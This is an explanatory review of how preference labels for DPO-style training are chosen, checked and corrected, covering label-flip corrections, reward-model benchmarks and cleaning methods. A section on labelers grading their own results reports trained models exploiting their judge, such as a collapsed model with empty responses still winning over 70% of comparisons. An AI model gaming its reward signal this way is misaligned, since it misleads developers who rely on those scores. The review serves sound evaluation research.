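The original UltraFeedback data, with GPT-4's labels and responses from older models, raised the DPO average by 3.7 points. Applying UltraFeedback's rule to the new responses with the Qwen judge's labels raised it by 3.6. The new data raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by more than the original data did (7.2 points against 3.0), but it left the IFEval score unchanged, while the original data raised it. Since the responses and the labeler both changed, their effects may have offset each other.

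The unlabeled pairs, which follow the Delta Learning Hypothesis, ranked first with DPO but seventh with IPO and sixth with SimPO. The researchers report a significant drop with both IPO and SimPO, but the gain fell only with IPO, from 13.7 to 9.8 points. With SimPO it was 14.5, slightly higher than with DPO. The unlabeled pairs lost their lead mainly because most other datasets improved much more.

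Much of that change comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. Without it, the unlabeled pairs and UltraFeedback's rule gave nearly equal average gains of 4.0 and 4.1 points with IPO, and 4.9 and 5.3 points with SimPO. DPO training also used three passes through the data, while IPO and SimPO used one pass and a lower learning rate. The ranking therefore reflects each method's tuned settings as well as its loss.

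Melikidze and colleagues attribute the weaker result to a lack of diversity, since the same two Qwen models write every pair. Their reward-model results fit this explanation. A reward model trained on the unlabeled pairs improved by 10.0 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 27.8 for random pairs and 33.9 for the best rule. Always preferring one model's responses over another's evidently works better for training a chatbot than for training a reward model, which has to compare responses from many sources.

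### Labelers that grade their own results

If the labeler also grades the trained model, a high score may mean only that the model has learned to produce responses that labeler prefers. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used online DPO, in which the model keeps producing new responses during training and a labeler judges them. The same labeler then compared the trained model with its starting point. As a separate check, the study measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge and common sense.

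The study mainly tested whether choosing pairs cleverly beats choosing them at random, and it rarely did. The runs with random pairs can also be used to compare labelers, because the prompts, starting models and number of updates stayed the same. The labelers were an older and weaker reward model based on DeBERTa, the safety-oriented Beaver, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Qwen3, and GPT-5-mini. Each table cell shows the win rate according to the labeler itself, then the change in benchmark accuracy in points, averaged over three runs.

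| Prompts and labeler | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | 74%, −11.5 | 98%, −5.3 | 79%, −12.4 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | 86%, −1.3 | 60%, 0.0 | 55%, −9.6 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork-Reward-V2 | 77%, +0.2 | 61%, +1.2 | 74%, +0.3 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 86%, +0.1 | 85%, +0.5 | 69%, +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | 81%, +1.1 | 74%, +0.9 | 77%, +1.2 |
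| UltraFeedback, Skywork-Reward-V2 | 46%, −10.4 | 43%, −9.4 | 53%, −9.6 |

Oh and colleagues write that models trained with DeBERTa often reached win rates above 90% while losing more than 10 points of benchmark accuracy, but no model's averages show both. The two models that lost more than 10 points had average win rates of 74% and 79%, and the one with a 98% win rate lost 5.3 points.

The spread between runs explains the mismatch. Llama's three win rates had a mean of 73.7% and a standard deviation of 38.7 points. Since no win rate can exceed 100%, one run must have ended near 29% and the other two above 90%. By the same reasoning, one Gemma run ended near 42% and the others at about 95% or higher. The benchmark losses vary just as widely, which is consistent with one run losing around 30 points. The labeler probably did detect the worst collapses, but Qwen's win rate was 98% despite a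 smaller, more consistent decline.

A run with Beaver as the labeler is a clearer example of a labeler failing to detect a collapse. Gemma-2B's responses averaged 206 characters at the start and 4 after 300 updates. By update 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty. Beaver still preferred the trained model to the original more than 70% of the time.

The ranking of labelers also reversed between datasets. On harmlessness prompts, models trained on DeBERTa's labels lost accuracy, while those trained on Skywork's did not. On UltraFeedback prompts, the Skywork-labeled models lost 9 to 10 points on average, with standard deviations of 16 to 18, while the DeBERTa-labeled models gained about 1. A weak labeler is therefore not the only cause of collapse. Each setting had only three runs, and probably one run failed in each set that lost accuracy on average, so there are too few runs to show which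 labeler is safer.

Training on UltraFeedback labels from GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or GPT-5-nano caused no such losses. Qwen2.5-7B reached win rates of 53% to 58%, and its benchmark accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points. However, those runs used a larger model and a learning rate one-fifth as high, either of which could have prevented a collapse.

Win rates from different labelers are not comparable in any of these runs. On harmlessness prompts, Qwen3-1.7B won 98% of comparisons when DeBERTa was both labeler and judge, and 61% when Skywork was both. The gap may mean that DeBERTa's labels produced a better model, or only that a high win rate is easier to reach with DeBERTa as judge. A fair comparison would have every labeler, and at least one outside grader, score all the trained models.

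### Whether a labeler's benchmark score predicts the trained model

Developers usually choose a labeler by its benchmark score because training a model with every candidate is expensive. Frick and colleagues tested this practice with nine top reward models. The reward models that ranked higher on RewardBench tended to produce worse models when used for training.

A reward model's accuracy on 16,038 earlier Chatbot Arena votes best predicted the Arena results of the model trained with it. The best measures based on these votes reached a correlation of 0.77 with those results. Accuracy on checkable answers was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of about 0.60, calculated from the table of Arena scores. InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter reward model was more accurate on checkable answers than its 7-billion-parameter one (63% against 60%), but the model trained with it scored 31 points lower.

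Nine models is a small sample for this kind of test. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the interval for 0.60 includes zero. The researchers also compared dozens of combinations of metric and subject, so chance has probably inflated the strongest correlation somewhat.

A benchmark's predictive value also depended on how it summarized its results. How well a reward model ranked whole chat models, rather than individual responses, had almost no relation to the outcome. Its results in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that training exploits any area where the labeler is weak, which would mean that a high average can hide the weakness that matters most.

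Accuracy on the earlier Arena votes was the best predictor, but it had an advantage because Arena visitors also supplied the final grades. A labeler whose choices match these visitors' preferences will train a model they like. When the researchers adjusted the final scores for response style, accuracy on the earlier votes became slightly less predictive, while the results for checkable answers did not change. This fits the view that labelers apply different standards, and that a benchmark is informative to the extent that its labels reflect the preferences of whoever will judge the finished model.

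RewardBench 2 has a better reputation than its predecessor. Melikidze and colleagues describe it as highly correlated with later performance, and they used it to choose how to turn their judge's output into scores. But they rejected its top-ranked labeler, Skywork-Reward-V2, because of the models trained on its labels. On the benchmark, Skywork-Reward-V2 led their judge by the most on following precise instructions (65.6 against 36.9) and staying relevant to the question (98.3 against 79.2), while the judge was slightly ahead on factual accuracy.

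Yu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the labeler with the higher benchmark score also trained the better model. Their judge scored 92.7 on the first RewardBench, against 86.7 for GPT-4o. One comparison of two labelers cannot establish a trend, but it shows that benchmark scores and training results sometimes agree. Developers can use a benchmark to rule out a labeler that often prefers wrong answers. To choose between two good labelers, they would learn more from training a small model on each one's choices for the same pairs and having a third party grade both models.

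## Whether wrong labels can be found and corrected

A developer who already has a labeled dataset can try to repair it instead of changing the labeler, by dropping suspect pairs, reversing their labels, or giving them less weight in the loss. All of these methods require some evidence that a label is wrong. UltraFeedback has no answer key, so the evidence is usually another model's judgment.

### Keeping only the pairs on which two labelers agree

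The simplest remedy is to have a second labeler judge every pair and drop the pairs on which the two disagree. Suppose each labeler is right on 75% of pairs and their errors are independent. Both are right on 56.25% of pairs and both are wrong on 6.25%, so the filter keeps 62.5% of the pairs, and 90% of those have the right label. If the labelers instead share errors and are both wrong on 15% of pairs, each is wrong alone on another 10%, and both are right on the remaining 65%. The filter then keeps 80% of the pairs, but only 81% of those have the right label.

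Under the earlier rule, random errors at rate e multiply a dataset's worth for training by (1 − 2e)². If the two labelers are equally accurate, each is right on half of the pairs they dispute. The stored labels on those pairs are no better than chance, so dropping them removes noise but no signal. If the labelers agree on a share k of the pairs, keeping only those pairs makes the dataset worth 1/k times as much. That is a gain of 60% with independent errors and 25% in the example with shared errors. ArmoRM agrees with about 74.6% of UltraFeedback's labels, so filtering with it would shrink the dataset from 61,100 pairs to about 45,600 and make it worth about a third more, provided the two labelers are equally accurate and their errors are random.

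Removing the pairs on which two labelers disagree does not remove a bias they share. If both favor long responses, every label that reflects this bias stays, and these labels make up a larger share of the smaller dataset.

When the second labeler is clearly more accurate than the first, reversing the stored labels on disputed pairs is better than dropping those pairs. For example, if the stored labels are right 70% of the time and the second labeler 90%, with independent errors, the second labeler is right on 79% of the disputed pairs. If the two are equally accurate, each is right on half of the disputed pairs, so reversing the labels doesn't improve them.

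### Checking labels with a committee of reward models

More labelers give a finer measure of how suspect a label is. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) used eight reward models, including ArmoRM and PairRM, to check the human labels in HH-RLHF. All eight agreed with the human label on 37% of pairs, only one to three agreed on 19%, and none agreed on 7%.

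Three annotators then judged 160 of these pairs again, with the extra options "both are good" and "both are bad", and explained their choices. The researchers used these explanations to identify six sources of unreliable labels. When all eight models and the annotators rejected the label, 64% of cases were plain labeling mistakes, though the sample had at most 40 pairs. When the annotators disagreed with each other, it was mostly because their tastes, criteria or thresholds differed. In many pairs from the harmlessness part of the dataset, both responses were bad, so neither label could be right.

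The cleaning method treats these sources differently. It reverses a label that all eight models reject, removes harmlessness pairs whose label only one to three models support, and keeps the remaining disagreements to preserve variety in people's preferences. On 100 prompts judged by GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of comparisons with the same model trained on the original data. Accuracy at predicting preferences also rose from 72% to 83%, but each model was apparently tested on its own version of the test set, and cleaning makes a test set easier.

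*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 data-cleaning methods on four datasets. The most successful method used a committee of six reward models and removed a pair when more than half of them disagreed with its label. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to Llama-3-8B's responses after DPO.

| Dataset | Original labels | Rejected pairs removed | Rejected labels reversed |
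|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Yeh and Li tested five ways of finding suspect pairs, and compared removing those pairs with reversing their labels. Removal gave the higher score in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Reversing a label helps only if the other response is better. The researchers read 50 of the pairs that the committee had rejected in HelpSteer2 and found many with poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Some of the rejected labels were correct, so reversing them added errors.

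UltraFeedback benefited least from cleaning, with only three of the 13 methods raising its average score. The models from all 13 methods still won or tied 58% to 69% of comparisons against the model trained on uncleaned data. Because ties count as successes, though, a model that is no better than its opponent can score above 50%. The committee's filter slightly raised the UltraFeedback score for two other starting models and slightly lowered it for two. Another method used reward models trained on UltraFeedback itself, and its score fell steadily as it removed more pairs, from 3.99 with 10% removed to 3.73 with 40% removed.

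Yeh and Li acknowledge that without a ground truth they cannot measure how many wrong labels a method catches or how many correct ones it discards. A higher score after cleaning shows that the grader preferred the model trained on the remaining pairs, but the score could also rise because the filter removed correctly labeled pairs that were unhelpful for training.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

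Two older remedies keep every pair and change the loss. They assume that a random process has reversed a share e of the labels and that the developer knows e. The ordinary DPO loss on a pair with implicit margin m is ℓ(m) = −log σ(m), and ℓ(−m) is the loss with the label reversed.

Conservative DPO, or cDPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, applies label smoothing. It gives each label a weight of 1 − e and its reversal a weight of e:

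L = (1 − e) · ℓ(m) + e · ℓ(−m)

Robust DPO, or rDPO, from Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the reversed term and rescales:

L = [ (1 − e) · ℓ(m) − e · ℓ(−m) ] / (1 − 2e)

The subtraction makes the loss correct on average. If a pair's correct label gives margin m, its recorded label gives m with probability 1 − e and −m with probability e. Averaging the loss over these two cases cancels the ℓ(−m) terms and leaves ℓ(m) with the coefficient (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e, which cancels the denominator. The expected loss is therefore ℓ(m), the same as with clean labels.

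Compared with DPO, cDPO lowers the weight on each pair and rDPO raises it. DPO's weight is σ(−m), where m is the margin. cDPO subtracts e, the assumed rate of wrong labels. If e = 0.25, the weight reaches zero at a margin of 1.1, so training doesn't push the margin any higher, even on a pair the model memorizes. rDPO adds e/(1 − 2e), which is 0.5 for the same e. Training then starts with twice DPO's weight on every pair, including those with wrong labels, and relies on the correctly labeled majority to outweigh them.

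cDPO also shrinks preferences that the flips have already shrunk. In the earlier example, where 25% random flips turn a 90% win rate into 70%, smoothing by the same amount moves the target to 60%. rDPO moves it back to 90%. In Luo and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiment with 30% flips, where both corrections used the true rate, the win rate against DPO on unflipped labels was 29.9% for cDPO, 34.5% for ordinary DPO and 40.0% for rDPO. rDPO thus recovered about a third of the loss.

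Neither correction works when the flip rate depends on the kind of pair. The labeler described earlier reverses 65% of labels on one kind of pair, which turns a true win rate of 90% into 38%. rDPO corrects for the overall flip rate of 25%, which lowers the 38% to 26%, even further from the true rate.

### Judging pairs one by one during training

Newer methods use the model in training to decide which labels to trust. In PLC-DPO, Cho and colleagues treat every label as clean, flipped or tied. They first convert the implicit margin into a standardized margin,

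z = (m − μ) / s

where μ and s are running estimates of the average and standard deviation of recent margins. Each state then gets a score, apart from a constant that sets its starting weight:

- clean: z / 0.55
- flipped: −z / 0.55
- tied: −|z| / 1.15

The method applies a softmax to the scores and uses the results to weight three losses: ℓ(m) for clean labels, ℓ(−m) for flipped labels, and log(1 + e^|m|), which is lowest at a margin of zero, for ties. The first 7% of training uses plain DPO because early margins carry little information. After that, the corrected loss gets more weight the more one state dominates.

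Because z measures distance from the average, PLC-DPO can rate a pair as probably flipped even when the model agrees with its label. If the average margin is 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has z = −1. With equal starting weights, PLC-DPO would rate it 91% flipped, 6% tied and 2% clean, even though the model gives the labeled winner a 62% chance of being preferred. In one test, the researchers flipped 5% of labels, but PLC-DPO rated "flipped" the most probable state for 26% of pairs.

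PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, while the next-best method won 55.5%. PLC-DPO averaged 60.7% on UltraFeedback and 74.3% on HH-Golden, but only 50.6% and 50.2% on two datasets that the researchers consider comparatively clean. In a separate test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, most of the benefit came from reversing labels. Removing the flipped state, which reverses them, cut the average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the tied state cut it only to 57.6%.

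RW-DPO, from Luo and colleagues, gives each pair a reliability weight w between 0 and 1. The probability of the observed label is

w · σ(m) + (1 − w) · σ(−m)

At w = 1, RW-DPO is ordinary DPO. At w = 0.5 the pair has no effect, and at w = 0 its label is reversed. A penalty discourages low weights, so a pair keeps w = 1 unless the model contradicts its label clearly enough. In the language-model experiment, the threshold was a margin 0.85 robust standard deviations below zero. Unlike PLC-DPO, RW-DPO doesn't subtract the average margin, so only labels that the model actually contradicts can lose weight. With the experiment's settings, weights could not fall below about 0.54, so RW-DPO could nearly remove a suspect pair's effect but never reverse its label.

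The table compares both methods with the earlier DPO results, after two training passes over UltraFeedback with randomly flipped labels. Win rates are again against DPO trained on unflipped labels, and accuracy is how often the model agrees with unflipped test labels.

| Measure and method | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Win rate, PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
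| Win rate, RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |
| Accuracy, DPO | 66.7 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Accuracy, PLC-DPO | 64.0 | 63.6 | 62.7 | 61.0 |
| Accuracy, RW-DPO | 65.1 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 61.2 |

Finding the flipped labels cannot explain all of RW-DPO's advantage over DPO. With 30% of labels flipped, RW-DPO flagged 18% of pairs, and half of those were real flips. It missed 70% of the flips, so about 21% of all labels were wrong and still had full weight. DPO scored 41.7% when trained with a similar share of wrong labels, while RW-DPO scored 55.1%.

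A more likely explanation is that both methods speed up training. After one pass with no flips added, RW-DPO had a win rate of 48.8% and PLC-DPO 48.5%, compared with 37.8% for DPO. Luo and colleagues note that reducing the weight of contradicted pairs makes the margins grow, and the DPO model was still improving when training stopped. GPT-4's own mistakes may account for some of this gain, but RW-DPO removed only about 3% of the total weight in this setting. Training plain DPO for longer, or at a higher learning rate, would show how much of the advantage comes from faster training.

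### What a single label can reveal

Every method that works pair by pair faces a limit that Luo and colleagues prove for an idealized case. Suppose the true margin d is known, on the Bradley-Terry scale, and half of all labels are flips. From one label, the chance of misjudging whether it was flipped is at least

1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

which is 50% for an exact tie, 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. At a margin of 1, 27% of honest labels favor the worse response and look exactly like flips.

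Flips are less common than that in real data, so a suspicious label at a small margin is even harder to interpret. If 25% of labels are flips, a label that contradicts a true margin of 1 is a flip only 48% of the time, so leaving it alone is more likely to be right. Reversing it is more likely to be right when the margin is above ln 3, or about 1.1. At a margin of 3, 87% of contradicting labels are flips.

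Finding every flipped label requires margins that grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs. For UltraFeedback, every pair would need a margin of about 11, which means the worse response would win roughly one in 60,000 comparisons whose labels were not flipped. Near-ties have margins far below that, so no dataset that contains them can meet the requirement. If the flips are random, however, the undetected ones are mostly on pairs where a wrong label does little harm to quality.

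Real methods also have to estimate the margin. Luo and colleagues tested RW-DPO in simulations where the model of preferences was correct and flips occurred only at true margins of at least 3.5. It found 95% of the flips, and 91% of the pairs it flagged were flips. On the language model, it found about 30% of the flips, and only 24% to 50% of the pairs it flagged were flips, depending on the flip rate.

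### Errors or a shared taste

Cho and colleagues also tested PLC-DPO's flip score on labels that nobody had flipped on purpose. On 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the score predicted which stored labels a Skywork-Reward-V2 model rejected, with an AUROC of 0.779. This means a random pair whose label the model rejected had a higher flip score than a random pair whose label it accepted about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

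The model in training had no access to Skywork's scores, so the match is evidence that both detect something real about the pairs, though not necessarily labeling errors. Near-ties tend to have below-average margins, which raises their flip score, and any second labeler is most likely to disagree on them. The two models may also share a preference that GPT-4 lacks, for instance about formatting or length. In either case, the AUROC would be well above 50% even if none of the rejected labels were mistakes.

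Tests with deliberately flipped labels gave mixed results. With 20% of labels flipped, the score separated flipped pairs from the rest with an AUROC of 0.731. When the researchers put the flips in hard pairs, the AUROC ranged from 0.293 with 5% flips, which is worse than guessing, to 0.592 with 30%. Luo and colleagues found that PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. However, they recomputed those corrections from the finished model, and the results may differ from the corrections applied during training. Cho and colleagues themselves warn against reading the three states as a "ground-truth audit of the dataset".

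A Skywork-Reward-V2 model supplied the win rates for RW-DPO and most of those for PLC-DPO, which makes them weak evidence that the methods corrected wrong labels. If PLC-DPO tends to reverse the labels that Skywork rejects, its training data moves toward Skywork's choices, and Skywork then prefers the resulting model, whether the reversals fixed mistakes or replaced one taste with another. RW-DPO's results are also ambiguous, because as more labels were flipped, its win rate under Skywork held up while its agreement with GPT-4's unflipped labels fell from 65.1% to 61.2%.

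Cho and colleagues checked PLC-DPO with a second grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark, Skywork had preferred PLC-DPO's responses to DPO's 76.9% of the time, and Claude preferred them 61.3% of the time. On AlpacaEval 2, Skywork preferred them 61.4% of the time and Claude 56.8%, with Claude judging 200 of the 805 prompts. Claude still preferred PLC-DPO's responses more than half the time, but the margin above 50% was 40% to 60% smaller than with Skywork. Some of the original advantage therefore probably reflects preferences specific to Skywork. With so few prompts, Claude's results are also only about two standard errors above 50%.

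A cleaner test would use pairs with checkable answers. Researchers could flip a known share of the labels, apply the correction, and score the trained model against the answer key. For UltraFeedback, people could judge a sample of the reversed pairs without seeing which response GPT-4 preferred.

### What correction does to a minority standard

Suppose that 70% of people prefer a detailed answer to a certain kind of question, 30% prefer a brief one, and every label is correct. The margin that minimizes DPO's loss reproduces this split. rDPO with an assumed flip rate of 25% changes it to 90 to 10. A method that reverses every label that disagrees with the model's prediction can push it close to 100 to 0. The correction has then removed a real preference for brief answers, and the trained model will favor detailed answers more strongly than people do.

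Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, state this assumption openly. For an algorithm that seeks one shared preference, they write, structured disagreements between people are "functionally equivalent to noise". Their method estimates a reliability η for each annotator and the probability that each label is correct:

w = pη / [ pη + (1 − p)(1 − η) ]

where p is the model's current probability for the labeled winner. If p = 0.2, a label from an annotator with η = 0.9 has w = 0.69 and still counts mostly as given. The same label from an annotator with η = 0.6 has w = 0.27, and training mostly reverses it. Each annotator's reliability is then updated to the average w of their labels. Someone who consistently prefers brief answers will lose reliability for disagreeing with the majority, and the method will then trust that person's other labels less as well.

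The researchers prove that the estimates converge to each annotator's true reliability if the model already matches the collective preference, but the proof assumes that such a preference exists. They report gains of up to 7.0 points on AlpacaEval 2. Cho and colleagues tested a later version of the method, RE-PO, which won an average of 49.2% of comparisons with DPO.

On UltraFeedback, a correction method may treat labels that favor the safer response as flipped by mistake. The stored labels appear to lean toward helpfulness, so labels that favor safety would be exceptions to the pattern the model learns. Agreement filtering would remove the same labels if the second labeler also leans toward helpfulness.

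### Keeping several labels or a soft label

A soft label records how strongly the evidence favors a response. It can be the share of labelers who chose that response or a probability calculated from scores. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares two ways to train on a soft label p̂, the probability that the chosen response is better. One is cDPO with a separate smoothing rate of 1 − p̂ for each pair. The other, geometric averaging, multiplies the margin inside the DPO loss:

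L = −log σ( (2p̂ − 1) · m )

The multiplier is 0.9 for a 95–5 split and 0.1 for a 55–45 split, so near-ties hardly affect training. With cDPO, a 55–45 pair pulls the model toward that exact split and can undo a larger margin learned from other pairs.

The researchers simulated soft labels with Google's PaLM 2 model. Geometric averaging helped most when most labels were moderately confident, and cDPO did poorly under the same conditions. In a small example with 100 possible actions, cDPO reproduced the training distribution accurately, but its most probable action had a low reward because low-reward actions were common in the data.

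The better method therefore depends on the developer's aim. Smoothing with vote shares preserves a 70–30 split, which suits a model that should reflect how opinion divides. A model trained with geometric averaging usually writes better responses by the majority's standard, but every pair still pushes it toward the majority's choice, so it still moves away from the minority's preference, though more slowly.

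Soft labels need information that binarization discards, such as UltraFeedback's original scores. If a developer treats the score gap as a Bradley-Terry margin, a pair scored 4.5 and 4.25 gets p̂ = 0.56 and one scored 4.5 and 2 gets 0.92. These values reflect only GPT-4's confidence, and its score gaps imperfectly predict how other models rate the pair. Votes from several labelers would add outside evidence, but if the labelers' errors are correlated, they would add less than the same number of independent votes.

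Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, collect several people's labels for each pair, estimate how reliable each annotator is, and give more weight to pairs with a strong consensus. This weighting suits questions with a right answer. When people disagree about length, tone or when to refuse, low consensus may accurately reflect their preferences. A developer can store each labeler's verdict separately and decide later whether to average them, follow one group, or train the model to ask what the user wants.
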